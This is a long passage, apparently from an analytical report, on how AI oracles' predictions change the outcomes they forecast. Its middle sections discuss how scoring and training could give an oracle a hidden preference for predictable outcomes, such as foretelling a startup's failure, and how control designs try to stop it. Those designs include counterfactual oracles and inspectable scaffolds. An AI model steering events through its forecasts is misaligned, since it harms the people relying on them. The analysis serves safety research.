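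Perdomo also proved that predictions can pass every such test that changes smoothly with the announcement and still explain none of the variation in outcomes. For example, if the bank regulators announce 50 per cent for every bank, they are right on average, but a saver can't use their forecast to tell which bank to avoid.

### The person who does the opposite

A single stubborn person might also seem to defeat any oracle. If the oracle tells him he will have tea, he orders coffee. Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, called such a person contrapredictive, meaning he cares more about proving the predictor wrong than about which option he gets.

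Scriven argued that writing the prediction down and keeping it from the man isn't enough to stop him from defying it. If he knows everything the predictor knows about him and can do the same calculations, he can work out the prediction and order the other drink. If the predictor's information implies that he will have tea, he has coffee, so the information must have been wrong. Scriven concluded that the predictor's information either implies a false prediction or implies none at all. The predictor might still guess correctly, but would have no good reason to trust the guess.

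Predicting that the man will do the opposite of whatever the predictor predicts doesn't help, because it doesn't specify which drink he will order. If the café sells 40 drinks, knowing that he won't have tea still leaves 39. Adding a second predictor who watches the first doesn't help either if the man knows what the second one knows and wants to defeat her too.

In *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966), the philosopher David Lewis and Jane Shelby Richardson pointed out that this argument has a gap because it requires both the predictor and the man to finish their calculations. The predictor has to work out what the man will do, including any calculation the man makes about the predictor, and the man has to work out what the predictor will conclude. Each may therefore need more computing power when the other has more.

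If the predictor and the man each need 10 units of computing plus half of what the other has, both can finish with 20 units. But if each needs one unit more than the other has, they can't both finish, because each would need more than the other. When only the predictor finishes, the prediction is correct, because the man never discovers what it was. When only the man finishes, the predictor fails because it lacks computing power, which more power could fix. Lewis and Richardson saw no reason to believe that both could always finish. They accepted that any given predictor could meet someone it couldn't predict, but not that anyone could be unpredictable to every possible predictor.

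Their reply suggests that an oracle with far more computing power than a person could often predict what that person will do if it kept the prediction secret. The reply doesn't apply to an oracle that announces its predictions, because someone who has just heard the prediction has nothing left to calculate.

A public oracle can sometimes succeed by announcing a probability. Scriven thought that a contrapredictive person could falsify probabilistic predictions too. If the person hears that he will choose from one half of the menu r per cent of the time, he can choose from it 100 − r per cent of the time. This works unless r is 50, when following the rule makes the prediction come true. He therefore needs an exception for 50, such as always ordering tea when he hears that number. His reaction function then has a jump, like the flood town's.

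The argument shows that some announcements about some people can't be right, but it applies much less to the predictions a government would want. A few hundred contrary voters can't make a national forecast much less accurate, and many of them would cancel each other out. An AI can also tell the man in the café what would happen if he drank the coffee, without predicting whether he will order it. A consequence query leaves the choice to him, so he can't make a true answer false by ordering or refusing the coffee.

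### When people think an AI has predicted their choice

Some people do the reverse and act as though a prediction binds them. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) describes four online studies with 1,305 participants, based on Newcomb's paradox, a philosophical puzzle. In the main task, participants can take both box A and box B, or only box B. Box A always contains $1. Box B contains $3 if an AI has predicted that the participant will take only box B, and nothing if it has predicted that they will take both. The researchers don't reveal the prediction until after the choice, but they explain that the contents of box B can no longer change.

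Taking both boxes therefore always pays a dollar more. In the first study, 41 of 100 people still took only box B when they thought an AI had made the prediction, compared with 26 of 100 when a random wheel had decided what was in the box. In the second study, with 601 people, about 15 per cent took only box B when a random generator decided, 45 per cent with an AI, and 42 per cent after chatting with the AI first. The AI ended that chat by claiming to know what they would do next, which seems to have made no difference.

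In the first two studies combined, the odds of giving up the sure dollar were 3.39 times as high with an AI (95 per cent confidence interval 2.45 to 4.70). People behaving this way would earn 10.7 per cent less than people who always took both boxes if the AI always filled box B, and 42.9 per cent less if it always left the box empty.

There was no actual prediction. In the first study, the researchers had programmed the "AI" to fill box B every time. They also compared separate groups of people, so the results don't show any individual changing their mind. But they assigned people to the groups at random, so the difference between the groups is good evidence that believing in a prediction affected some people's choices.

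Naito and Shirado don't call these choices irrational. Philosophers have long disagreed about the paradox, and some think a person facing a reliable predictor should take only box B, because people who do so tend to find it full. By that reasoning, if the AI is right with probability q, taking only box B pays 3q dollars on average, and taking both pays 1 + 3(1 − q) dollars. Taking only box B therefore pays more only when q is above two-thirds. Participants in the second study put the AI's accuracy at about 62 per cent on average, and those who gave up the dollar didn't rate it detectably higher than the others did. Many who gave up the dollar may have had a vaguer sense that the AI already knew what they would do.

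Predictions from human experts also have this effect. A third study used imaginary situations, such as deciding whether to attend a job interview. People made the equivalent choice 11 per cent of the time without a prediction, 27 per cent with an AI's prediction and 37 per cent with a human expert's.

In the last study, people played five rounds and learned the AI's prediction after each one. For half of them, the AI always predicted that they would take both boxes, and more of them did so as the rounds went on. Across both halves of the study, the AI's accuracy rose from 50.7 to 59.2 per cent, although its predictions never changed. Naito and Shirado call this consistent with a self-fulfilling prophecy. A simpler explanation may be that people who kept finding box B empty learned to take the dollar. Either way, someone who saw only the rising accuracy might wrongly conclude that the AI was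 getting better at prediction.

### Election forecasts

An election forecast can change the result if it persuades some of the leading candidate's supporters that they don't need to vote.

*Projecting Confidence* (Westwood, Messing and Lelkes, 2020) first tested how people understand such forecasts, using 4,151 Americans and an imaginary Senate race. Some saw the candidate's expected share of the vote, some saw her chance of winning, and some saw both. The same polls can produce an expected share of 55 per cent and an 87 per cent chance of winning, so the two figures give essentially the same information. People who saw the 55 per cent figure expected her, on average, to get 56.5 per cent of the vote, while those who saw only the 87 per cent figure expected a landslide of 64.6 per cent.

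The researchers then had 1,171 people play a voting game for money. Each player started with $15 and joined one of two teams for each of five rounds. Voting cost $1 and raised the team's chance of winning, and players won or lost $2 depending on the result. When the forecast chance of winning moved 20 points away from even, the share of players who voted fell by 3.4 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.8 to 5.1), and at 40 points it fell by 6.9. Changes in the forecast vote share had no detectable effect on turnout.

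Hillary Clinton lost Michigan by 0.2 per cent in 2016, after forecasts had given her between a 70 and a 99 per cent chance of winning the presidency. A fall in turnout as large as the one in the game could easily have mattered, but only if it affected her supporters more than her opponent's. Westwood and colleagues found no evidence in the game that the effect depended on which side was ahead. They argue that the real effect may have been lopsided because the forecasting websites had mostly left-leaning audiences, which is plausible but hard to prove. A $1 fee is also quite unlike a trip to a polling station, and in their first experiment about 93 per cent of people said they would vote whichever forecast they saw.

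Real elections provide similar evidence. Some French overseas territories used to vote after exit polls from the mainland had come out. A study of the reform that changed this schedule found that voting after the exit polls had lowered turnout in those territories by 12 percentage points. Ordinary forecasts probably have a smaller effect, because a forecast a week before the vote leaves much more doubt than an exit poll on the day. Studies of American television networks that announced a winner before polls closed in the west found small drops in turnout there.

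Financial markets can react to a forecast even when it is wrong. On election night in 2018, the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight misread partial vote counts and briefly gave the Republicans a 60 per cent chance of keeping the House of Representatives. The odds of that outcome on the betting site PredictIt rose above 50 per cent, and US government bond yields jumped by 0.02 to 0.04 percentage points. Westwood and colleagues cite financial experts who doubted that the jump was random, because little else was happening. Traders apparently trusted the faulty forecast for a few minutes.

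### Why a successful warning looks like a mistake

On 16 March 2020 Neil Ferguson and colleagues at Imperial College London published a forecast that Covid-19 would kill about 510,000 people in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States if neither governments nor individuals did anything differently. They expected around 250,000 deaths in Britain even if the government tried to slow the virus but not suppress it. That day the prime minister asked people to avoid pubs and unnecessary contact, and a week later he ordered them to stay at home.

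The forecast almost certainly contributed to this change, though it is hard to say how much, because government advisers had seen some of the modelling before it came out and everyone had seen reports of overwhelmed hospitals in Italy. The figure of 510,000 deaths answered a consequence query about doing nothing, which isn't what Britain did. Two years later, fewer than 200,000 people in Britain had died of the disease, and some critics were still citing the 510,000 as a blunder.

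A false alarm and a successful warning can leave identical records. In the hospital example, an official who announces an 80 per cent risk every winter will see a shortage only about a third of the time. A critic can't tell from that record whether she exaggerates the danger or prevents it. If her agency loses public trust or funding because of these apparent mistakes, people may take fewer precautions the next time, and the hospitals may run out of beds.

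An oracle could make this confusion less likely by giving two figures, such as an 80 per cent risk if people carry on as usual and a 50 per cent risk once they have heard both figures. To give the second, it would have to work out how people would react to hearing both. After enough winters, anyone could check the 50 per cent figure against the record. The 80 per cent figure would remain as hard to check as the forecast for the buses the city never ran, unless another city ignored its own warning.

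## Who chooses when several predictions would each come true?

If several predictions would each come true once announced, whatever picks one of them also helps determine the outcome. That could be the oracle, the method its developers used to train it, or a rule they wrote in advance. Researchers have proposed several ways to keep the oracle from making this choice, but all of them still let its answer affect what happens.

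### A founder asks about her startup

Heitzig gives the example of a founder who asks an oracle how likely her startup is to succeed. Her investors will read the answer too. If it is confident, they put in more money and everyone works harder. If it is bleak, the money dries up. His formula for this reaction gives these figures:

| Announced chance of success | Actual chance after the announcement |
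|---|---|
| 0% | 5% |
| 10% | 10% |
| 40% | 31% |
| 70% | 67% |
| 80% | 80% |
| 85% | 85.5% |
| 90% | 90% |
| 100% | 95% |

Announcements of 10, 80 and 90 per cent all come true, but 80 is unstable. Near 80, a one-point change in the announcement moves the actual chance by about 1.17 points. If the oracle announces 79 per cent, the actual chance is slightly below 79. If it corrects the announcement to match, the chance falls further, and the corrections continue down to 10. If it starts at 81, they continue up to 90. A one-point change moves the actual chance by only half a point near 10 per cent and by about 0.8 points near 90, so errors there shrink with each correction.

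Instability is a good reason to avoid 80, but it doesn't help the oracle choose between 10 and 90. The founder's question doesn't either, because she asked how likely success was, not which future the oracle should help bring about. If the oracle told a thousand such founders 10 per cent, about 100 of their companies would succeed, and if it told them 90 per cent, about 900 would. Its forecasts would be accurate in both cases, and a founder who heard the lower figure might never discover that the higher one would also have come true.

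### How grading can favour failure

Developers often train forecasting systems to minimise squared error. Suppose a system announces a self-consistent probability p. The event then happens with probability p, giving a squared error of (1 − p)², and otherwise the error is p². On average the error is:

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

A different startup might have two self-consistent predictions for its chance of success, 5 and 70 per cent. Announcing 5 gives an average error of 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475, while announcing 70 gives 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. A predictor that minimised its error and took its own influence into account would therefore announce 5 per cent, and the company would almost certainly fail. The predictor would do this even without a goal of harming the company, because a nearly certain failure is easier to predict than a fairly likely success.

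The same grading wouldn't settle the first founder's case, because predictions of 10 and 90 per cent both give an average error of 0.09. It would only rule out 80 per cent, which gives 0.16. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, point out that for any question with two possible outcomes, graded by any proper scoring rule, the self-consistent prediction with the best score is always the highest or lowest available.

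Which of the two predictions wins depends on the scoring rule, so the people who write the rule may be choosing the outcome without realising it. Suppose they subtract the squared error, as before, but also add one point whenever a company succeeds. A forecaster with no influence gets the same bonus whatever it says, so the bonus doesn't change its best answer. But an oracle that can influence the second startup now scores 0.70 − 0.21 = 0.49 on average by announcing 70 per cent, and only 0.05 − 0.0475 = 0.0025 by announcing 5 per cent.

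Whether a real system would learn to favour predictable outcomes depends on its training. A system that learns only from records of old startups gets no reward for influencing them, because they succeeded or failed before it existed. The danger comes when developers grade a system on events that its own answers affected. If they release several versions and keep the one with the lowest error, they may keep the one that told founders they would fail, even though nobody intended that. Heitzig, citing work by Krueger and colleagues from 2020, suggests a hidden goal could plausibly emerge this way, such as a preference for worlds that are easier to predict.

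*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) assumes that a pure predictor would be "myopic", meaning that it makes each answer as accurate as possible and never gives an early answer to make later predictions easier. A myopic oracle wouldn't ruin companies now to make next year's economy easier to forecast. But myopia isn't enough to protect the second founder, because announcing 5 per cent lowers the oracle's error on her own question.

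Oesterheld and colleagues show that repeated retraining avoids the preference, because each round only fits the new prediction to the outcomes that followed the previous one and never rewards the system for its influence. The final prediction then depends on the starting guess. For the first founder, a starting guess of 40 per cent would lead to 31, 23, 17 and eventually 10, while a starting guess of 85 would lead to 90. The system has no preference about her company, but whether the company survives could still depend on chance in the system's initial settings.

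### When the best-scoring answer is false

In Merton's bank example, a false announcement can score better than the only self-consistent one. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that such cases exist for every strictly proper scoring rule. They also showed that if reactions vary smoothly and at random, then under fairly mild conditions the best-scoring prediction is almost never self-consistent, unless it is at the edge of the range, such as 0 or 100 per cent.

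Suppose a third startup has a 49 per cent chance of success if the oracle announces zero, and each point of announced confidence adds 0.3 points to that chance. Only an announcement of 70 per cent matches the chance it produces, and its average squared error is 0.21. If the oracle announces 85 per cent instead, the actual chance rises to 74.5 per cent and the average squared error falls to 0.201. Exaggerating reduces the error because it makes success more likely, and so easier to predict. The penalty for a wrong announcement grows with the square of the gap between the announced and actual chances, so a small exaggeration adds very little error, while even the first point of exaggeration makes the outcome more predictable.

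To see how large such errors might be, Oesterheld and colleagues simulated 948 randomly generated reactions to forecasts with five possible outcomes. The average distance between the best-scoring announcement and the actual probabilities was 0.10, roughly like overstating one outcome's probability by seven percentage points and understating another's by seven. The simulated reactions were simple, so the figure isn't an estimate for real forecasts, but it suggests that the errors needn't be tiny.

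Better scoring rules help only up to a point. For questions with two outcomes, and a known limit on how strongly people react to the prediction, Oesterheld and colleagues found rules that bring the best-scoring answer arbitrarily close to self-consistency. But these rules must reward accuracy heavily at some probabilities and hardly at all at others. With a human expert, this could mean paying millions of dollars for accuracy near two-thirds and a few cents near one-half. When there are three or more outcomes, such as a startup failing, being bought or going public, no proper scoring rule can guarantee arbitrarily accurate answers.

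In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) also found that proper scoring rules can reward experts for manipulating the world. He constructed a simple class of scoring rules that discourages manipulation in his model, which includes audits.

### Asking about the reaction as well

The founder could avoid much of this by asking how likely she is to succeed if investors put in two million dollars, and how likely if they put in nothing. If investment is the only way the oracle's answer can affect her company, each question has one correct answer, whatever the oracle announces. The investors then decide which situation comes about.

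Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, give the general condition for a conditional forecast to stay correct once it is announced. The forecast may affect the outcome only through the things that the question specifies. Such a forecast can stay correct even where any ordinary forecast would become false once announced. In the town where everyone leaves if the announced flood risk is above 50 per cent, an oracle can say that the chance of a drowning is 90 per cent if everyone stays and 10 per cent if everyone leaves, and both figures remain correct after the residents have heard them.

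It is hard to list everything the answer might affect. A gloomy forecast could also make the founder's best engineer resign or encourage a competitor to enter the market, and the founder would have to specify those reactions too. If she leaves one out, the answer may again depend on what the oracle announces. The mayor's question about the road charge has the same weakness.

Asking more specific questions doesn't fix the grading either. Boeken and colleagues prove that, even when a question meets their condition, ordinary proper scoring rules generally fail to reward correct answers. The forecast can still influence which situation comes about, and some situations are easier to predict than others. The expert in the earlier example could gain this way by steering a city towards a plan she expected to fail.

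Researchers have proposed two ways to repair the scoring of forecasts that affect their own outcomes. When someone makes a decision based on the forecasts, the forecaster's score can combine accuracy with how well things turn out for the decision-maker. Alternatively, the score can use an unbiased estimate of the distance between the forecast and the probabilities that result from making it. The first method gives the forecaster a stake in what happens, which is reasonable for a hired consultant but less attractive for an oracle whose designers want it to have no preferences about the world.

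### Answering as if nobody will read it

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed a counterfactual oracle, which predicts what would happen if nobody read its answer. They assumed the oracle was arbitrarily intelligent and determined to escape human control, and they aimed to give even such a system no reason to manipulate its readers.

The operators ask a question, then randomly decide whether to hide the answer. Suppose they hide 10 answers out of 1,000. For the other 990, they shut the oracle down without a reward before anyone reads the answer. No person ever sees the 10 hidden answers, but an automatic system later checks them against what happened and rewards the oracle for accuracy. Since the oracle earns rewards only for hidden answers, it can't gain from anything its readers do. Its best strategy is to predict what will happen if the answer stays hidden.

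Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea by having a small neural network predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw the prediction, each company made a fixed profit, ranging from 0 to 25. If people saw it, the company's profit was 70 per cent of that fixed figure plus 60 per cent of the prediction. The network learned to predict profits almost perfectly when its predictions were hidden, but its error never fell to zero when they were public.

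For example, a company might make 100 if nobody reads a prediction of its profit, but 70 plus 0.6 times the prediction if people do. The counterfactual oracle predicts 100, and once people read this, the profit becomes 70 + 60 = 130. The self-consistent prediction is 175, because 70 + 0.6 × 175 = 175. The oracle has no incentive to manipulate anyone, but it has still raised the company's profit by 30 per cent and given its readers a figure that is too low. Further training wouldn't correct the figure, because the oracle is already predicting what happens when nobody reads its answer.

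Heitzig objects that the reader is never in that world. Once the founder has read the answer, it describes a situation she isn't in if her behaviour depends on what she believes. This objection seems right whenever people react strongly. The counterfactual answer can still be a useful baseline, and it will be nearly correct when people react weakly. An investor who knew the 70 and 60 per cent rule could work out the 130 for himself, but if many investors did this, they might react differently, and the rule would no longer hold.

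The method also has practical drawbacks. Some people who ask won't get an answer, and the operators mustn't put the same question to a second oracle, because the first might then predict a world in which people read the second one's answer. Questions about actions are harder still. If a doctor asks whether a treatment will work, someone has to try the treatment in the cases where the answer is withheld, or there is no outcome for the oracle to predict. A city that asked about buying more buses would sometimes have to buy them without seeing the forecast. Few councils would agree to that, even though it would test some predictions about plans they might otherwise reject.

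Armstrong and O'Rourke also considered an oracle that can choose only from a short list of answers that people have judged safe. This makes it hard for the oracle to send a manipulative message, but it doesn't solve the founder's problem. Even if the only options are "10 per cent" and "90 per cent", the oracle's choice can still decide her company's future. They recommend asking such an oracle only questions where the best answer would be the same whether or not anyone heard it. They write that the worst questions are those where the oracle can make an unlikely possibility likely just by naming it.

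### Giving the choice to an inspectable program

The Scientist AI design by Bengio and colleagues separates the Predictor, which makes predictions, from the Scaffold, a program that decides which prediction to release. Developers train the Predictor on a fixed set of data and never reward or select it for the effects of its answers. The Scaffold is ordinary code that people can inspect.

The predictor can estimate the effects of each possible announcement, as it would for any other action. For the founder, the scaffold could query the predictor for the chance of success if the system announces 10 per cent, then repeat the query for every other figure. Each query has a single answer, so the predictor never has to choose between futures. The scaffold collects the announcements that would stay true and picks one using written criteria. If none would stay true, it can pick the one that comes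 closest. In the flood town, that would be 50 per cent, which would be wrong by 40 points.

Bengio and colleagues let the scaffold consider how well the predictor fits its data, how well calibrated it is, and how closely an announcement matches its own effects. The two predictions for the founder, 10 and 90 per cent, score equally on these criteria, because they come from the same predictor and each would come exactly true if announced. The scaffold can also prefer the announcement with the lower predicted risk of a harm the designers have specified. If that harm is bankruptcy, the scaffold should announce 90 per cent, but if the company makes spying software and the harm is the spread of such software, it should announce 10.

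The scaffold would then be choosing an answer based on its consequences, as an agent does. Bengio and colleagues accept this. They want any agency to be in code that auditors can read rather than in the predictor, where nobody might notice it. This is better for the founder, who could find out which rule was applied to her company and complain about it. But somebody still has to write the rule, and she may disagree with whoever writes it about what counts as harm.

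A rule that ignores consequences could also give odd results. If the scaffold always chose the self-consistent prediction closest to even odds, it would give the founder a prediction of 80 per cent, which is the only unstable option.

The design also depends on the training working as intended. Bengio and colleagues' main theorem puts an upper limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor. The limit is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialised ones with similar training error, times the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If at most one in a billion were dangerous, and training made them at most a thousand times more common, the chance would be at most one in a million. These figures are only illustrative, and nobody can currently calculate the real ones directly.

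Bengio and colleagues argue that dangerous predictors should be rare because the harms they consider require many coordinated mistakes. In one example, a predictor that screens a chatbot's replies has to misjudge 100 replies to each of 100 users before the harm occurs. This reasoning makes sense for a large plot, but one forecast could ruin a startup. The theorem is much less reassuring about small effects like that, even if they happen to thousands of companies.

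Bengio and colleagues also try to define mathematically what it means for training to ignore consequences. For example, suppose a number starts at zero and moves up or down by one at each step. If the predictor announces a chance between 25 and 75 per cent that the number will move up, that becomes the actual chance, so every announcement in that range comes true. A predictor could then steer the number towards 10 by announcing 75 per cent whenever it was below 10 and 25 per cent whenever it was above. Their definition rules this out because it requires an impartial predictor to treat up and down symmetrically. But they acknowledge that it doesn't rule out a predictor that keeps pushing the number back to zero, since that behaviour is also symmetrical.

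The theorem also covers only one predictor, not several whose answers affect each other, and it assumes that nobody has chosen the training data to steer the results. It doesn't cover what happens if developers train a later version on the outcomes of past predictions. If hundreds of companies failed because gloomy forecasts led investors to abandon them, the later version would be trained on those failures. A good predictor would account for the forecasts' role in causing them, but a weaker one might treat such companies as hopeless and forecast more failures.

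### Answering with a range

Heitzig proposes that the oracle report a set of probabilities instead of choosing one. He regards influence as the point of consulting an oracle, so he wants to remove only its choice of which one to report.

A set such as "somewhere between 0 and 100 per cent" is always correct but too broad to be useful. Heitzig also wants the answer to remain correct when people act on only part of it, because an investor who hears a range may act on the highest figure. His rule is to report the smallest set containing exactly those probabilities that could result if people adopted some part of the set as their answer. Under this rule, ignoring the answer also counts as adopting part of it.

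The search for that set begins with what would happen if the oracle said nothing. In Heitzig's model the startup then has a 40 per cent chance, so 40 goes into the set. If people heard 40 per cent, the chance would be 31, so 31 goes in too. People might now adopt 40, 31 or both, so the search works out what would happen in each case and adds the results. It repeats this step until no new values appear, and also adds any value that the results get ever closer to.

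For the startup, this gives a continuous range from 10 to about 26 per cent, plus separate values up to 40. The set leaves out 80 and 90 per cent, even though either would come true if the oracle announced it. The search starts at 40, below the unstable point at 80, so its results move down towards 10. If the answer must be a single continuous range, it is 10 to 40 per cent.

Heitzig defends leaving out the high figures by arguing that someone who started with no information and kept correcting the forecast would never reach them. The founder might reply that announcing 90 per cent just once would get her there at once. Heitzig also offers a more even-handed version, which starts the search with every self-consistent prediction in the set. For the startup, this version gives a range from 10 to 90 per cent.

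That range treats the possible futures equally, but it isn't much help to someone deciding whether to leave her job. If she would leave for any chance above 50 per cent, a range of 10 to 90 doesn't settle her decision, while 10 to 40 does. But precision is lost only on questions where the answer can affect the outcome. If nobody's reaction can affect the event, as with rain in Montreal, the range narrows to a single probability.

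When the oracle reports a range, whoever publicises its answer can still choose which part of the range comes true. If a newspaper turns "10 to 90 per cent" into a headline about a 90 per cent chance and investors believe it, the company's chance becomes 90 per cent, and the oracle's answer remains correct.

The oracle would also need to know how people would react to many answers it never gives. Heitzig lists this as an open question, since only the answer the oracle reports is followed by an outcome that anyone can check. He suggests training a network to estimate these reactions and using a separate search to assemble the range, much like the predictor and scaffold. Developers could then grade the network only on accuracy, as long as they never adjusted it based on which range the search produced.

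### What each answer does to the company

These remedies limit the oracle's discretion, but they leave its influence in place. Heitzig's formulas make it possible to compare what happens to the same startup after each answer:

| What the founder and investors hear | The company's actual chance of success |
|---|---|
| No answer | 40% |
| "40 per cent", from a counterfactual oracle | 31% |
| "10 per cent", if the scaffold's rule selects it | 10% |
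| "90 per cent", if the scaffold's rule selects it | 90% |
| "10 to 40 per cent", the smallest unbroken range | 22% |
| "10 to 90 per cent", the even-handed range | 41% |

The counterfactual oracle gains nothing from the company's failure, yet its answer lowers the chance of success by nine percentage points. Reporting the smallest unbroken range cuts that chance by almost half, even though the oracle has no choice about what to report. Only the even-handed range leaves the company about as likely to succeed as it would be with no answer, because it gives the founder very little information.

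The real choice is therefore which rule to install, and the developer or a regulator would probably make it once for everybody. If a thousand founders like this one asked for a forecast, about 220 of their companies would succeed under the rule that reports 10 to 40 per cent, compared with about 400 if the oracle gave no forecast. No founder could tell whether the rule had changed her own company's outcome.

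## How would shared predictions change collective decisions?

Groups that trust the same predictions may cooperate and settle disputes more easily, but they may also make the same mistakes at the same time. Shared predictions help most when people want compatible things but disagree about the facts, and much less when people can't trust each other's promises or disagree about what would count as success.

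### Avoiding a shared loss

Some of the clearest evidence that shared knowledge helps people cooperate comes from a game about climate negotiations. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) reports on 400 students who played it in groups of ten. Each player could buy up to ten poker chips for the group at €0.10 each, and up to ten more at €1 each. Every chip paid each of the ten players €0.05. If the group bought too few chips, every player lost about €15. Before buying, the players told each other how many chips they intended to buy, but they didn't have to keep their word.

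Half of the groups knew that they needed 150 chips. The other half knew only that they would need between 100 and 200, and that a spinning wheel would pick the number after they had bought their chips. Of the 20 groups that knew the threshold, 18 avoided the loss, while none of the other 20 did. Some groups of each type knew only that the loss would be between €10 and €20, but this made no significant difference.

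A known threshold gives each player a selfish reason to contribute. Suppose the threshold is 150 chips and the other nine players buy 15 each, for 135 in total. If the tenth player also buys 15, she pays €6 and the group is safe. If she buys 14, she saves €1 but loses €15 because the group falls short. But if she expects the others to buy nothing, she should buy nothing either, because she can't reach 150 alone and even a cheap chip costs more than it pays her. Each player therefore wants to do what the others do. Game theorists call this a coordination problem, and people can often solve it by talking beforehand.

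An unknown threshold changes the players' incentives. Suppose everyone has bought ten cheap chips, so the group has 100. Each further chip costs €1 and lowers the chance of the loss by one percentage point. The player who buys it gets €0.15 from the lower risk and €0.05 back, or €0.20 in all, while the ten players together get €2. The group would do best if everyone bought 20 chips, but each player does better by letting the others pay. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and talking didn't solve it. More than three-quarters of the players who didn't know the threshold bought fewer chips than they had promised, while 98 per cent of those who knew it bought at least as many as they had promised.

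An oracle that knew the threshold could turn this dilemma into a coordination problem, but a rough estimate wouldn't be enough. If the threshold could be anywhere in a range of R chips, one more chip is worth 15/R + 0.05 euros to its buyer. This covers the price of €1 only if R is below about 15.8. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested this by comparing groups that faced different ranges:

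| Possible threshold | Groups certain to avoid the loss |
|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 |

When the range was 145 to 155, the other six groups still had at least a 30 per cent chance of avoiding the loss. Narrowing the range from 100 chips to 20 would be an impressive scientific achievement, but it barely helped the players. Halving the range from 20 to 10 changed their behaviour sharply.

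Better forecasts usually arrive after people have started acting on poor ones. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) tested the effect of this in a similar game with ten rounds and groups of six. Groups that knew they needed $120 had, on average, a 90 per cent chance of avoiding the loss, compared with 42 per cent for groups that knew only that they needed between $0 and $240. Other groups learned halfway through that the figure was between $108 and $132, and their average chance was 61 per cent. They contributed significantly more after the warning, but with only ten groups of each type, the difference between 42 and 61 per cent wasn't statistically significant. Only two of the ten groups that received the warning contributed the $132 they needed to be certain of avoiding the loss.

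The participants played for small sums, and everyone in a group had the same amount to lose. Countries differ far more, and there may be no single climate threshold for an oracle to find. A government could still ask the oracle what would happen under a treaty that restricts trade with countries that refuse to join, as the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer did. Barrett and Dannenberg favour such penalties because the penalties give each country a reason to join even if nobody knows where the threshold is. An oracle might well predict the effects of a trade penalty more accurately than the collapse of an ice sheet.

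An oracle could also do harm by making a self-fulfilling prediction. If it announced that a group needing 150 chips would fail, and everyone believed it, no player would have a reason to buy a chip.

### Agreeing on who would win a war

Countries in a dispute may benefit from a shared forecast too, even when one side's gain is the other's loss. Fearon (1995) argues in *Rationalist Explanations for War* that because war harms both sides, both would usually prefer some division of what they are fighting over to a war. He asks what stops them from agreeing on one.

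Suppose countries A and B both claim territory worth 100, and a war would cost each of them 10. A thinks it has a 70 per cent chance of winning everything, so it values war at 70 − 10 = 60 and won't accept less. B puts its own chance at 60 per cent, so it won't accept less than 50. No division of 100 satisfies both. If both instead believe an oracle's forecast of 60 per cent for A and 40 per cent for B, A needs only 50 and B needs only 30. Any division that gives A between 50 and 70 is then at least as good as war for both of them.

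The two countries could in principle reach a shared forecast by telling each other what they know. Fearon argues that they often can't, because each gains from appearing stronger than it is. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders believed that Japan was too weak to dare attack. Japan had good intelligence about Russian weaknesses and knew much more than Russia did about how well the Japanese army would fight. But Russia would have had no reason to believe Japan's claims of strength, and explaining the plan of attack could have ruined it.

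A trusted oracle could remove the problem of boasting, but secrecy would be harder to deal with. The oracle would need each side's secrets to make the best forecast, and the forecast could reveal them. If A's announced chance of winning a war jumped from 60 to 75 per cent overnight, B would look for a new weapon or a hidden plan, and the chance might fall again once B found it.

Fearon also suggests that leaders may misjudge wars more because wars are too complicated to work out than because of secrets. He knew of no clear case in which leaders facing a stubborn opponent had lowered their estimate of their chances of winning. If complexity is the main reason for disagreement, an oracle could help a great deal using only information that both sides already have.

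Two sides that agree on who would probably win may still go to war if one doesn't know how great the other's losses from fighting would be. Suppose both accept the 60–40 forecast, and A thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that B's losses would be 10 and a 20 per cent chance that they would be only 2. B would accept 30 in the first case but insist on 38 in the second. A can safely demand 62, leaving B 38. If A demands 70 instead, it has an 80 per cent chance of getting 70 and a 20 per cent chance of a war worth 50 to it, for an average of 66, so it gains by risking war. B can't prevent this by announcing that it is willing to fight, because it would say so whatever its losses would be. An oracle would have to predict what B would do if A demanded 70, as well as who would win.

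### Forecasts don't make promises credible

A shared forecast can even lead to war. Suppose the territory is worth 100 in each of the next two decades, and whoever wins a war keeps it for both. Each side still loses 10 by fighting. B has a 70 per cent chance of winning now, but an oracle forecasts that A's growing army will reduce this to 20 per cent in the second decade.

If B fights now, it expects 0.7 × 200 − 10 = 130. If it waits, A can offer it at most the whole territory for the first decade, worth 100. In the second decade, A will leave B only 10, because fighting would then be worth 0.2 × 100 − 10 = 10 to B. Peace is therefore worth at most 110 to B, so B attacks.

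Both countries would do better under a permanent agreement that gave B 70 and A 30 in each decade. B would get 140 instead of 130, and A would get 60 instead of the 50 it expects from war. But once A was stronger, it would have no reason to keep the agreement, and B knows this. The accurate forecast causes the war in this case, because A could have made an offer that B would accept if both sides had expected B's chances to stay at 70 per cent.

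Fearon points out that such wars happen partly because the two sides agree about their relative power. The declining country fears the peace terms it would have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect to be attacked. German leaders in 1914 worried about the growth of Russian military power, though Fearon doubts that this worry alone caused the First World War. Powell (2006) argues that disputes over things that can't be divided are really commitment problems too. For example, two princes could draw lots for a throne, but the loser might fight anyway.

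An oracle could help both countries look for agreements that don't depend on trust, though it can't make A keep its word. Fearon notes that a rising power can sometimes avoid an attack by giving up some of what makes it stronger. The two sides could ask the oracle how handing over a fortress or a province would change their chances in a war.

### How true answers can lengthen every journey

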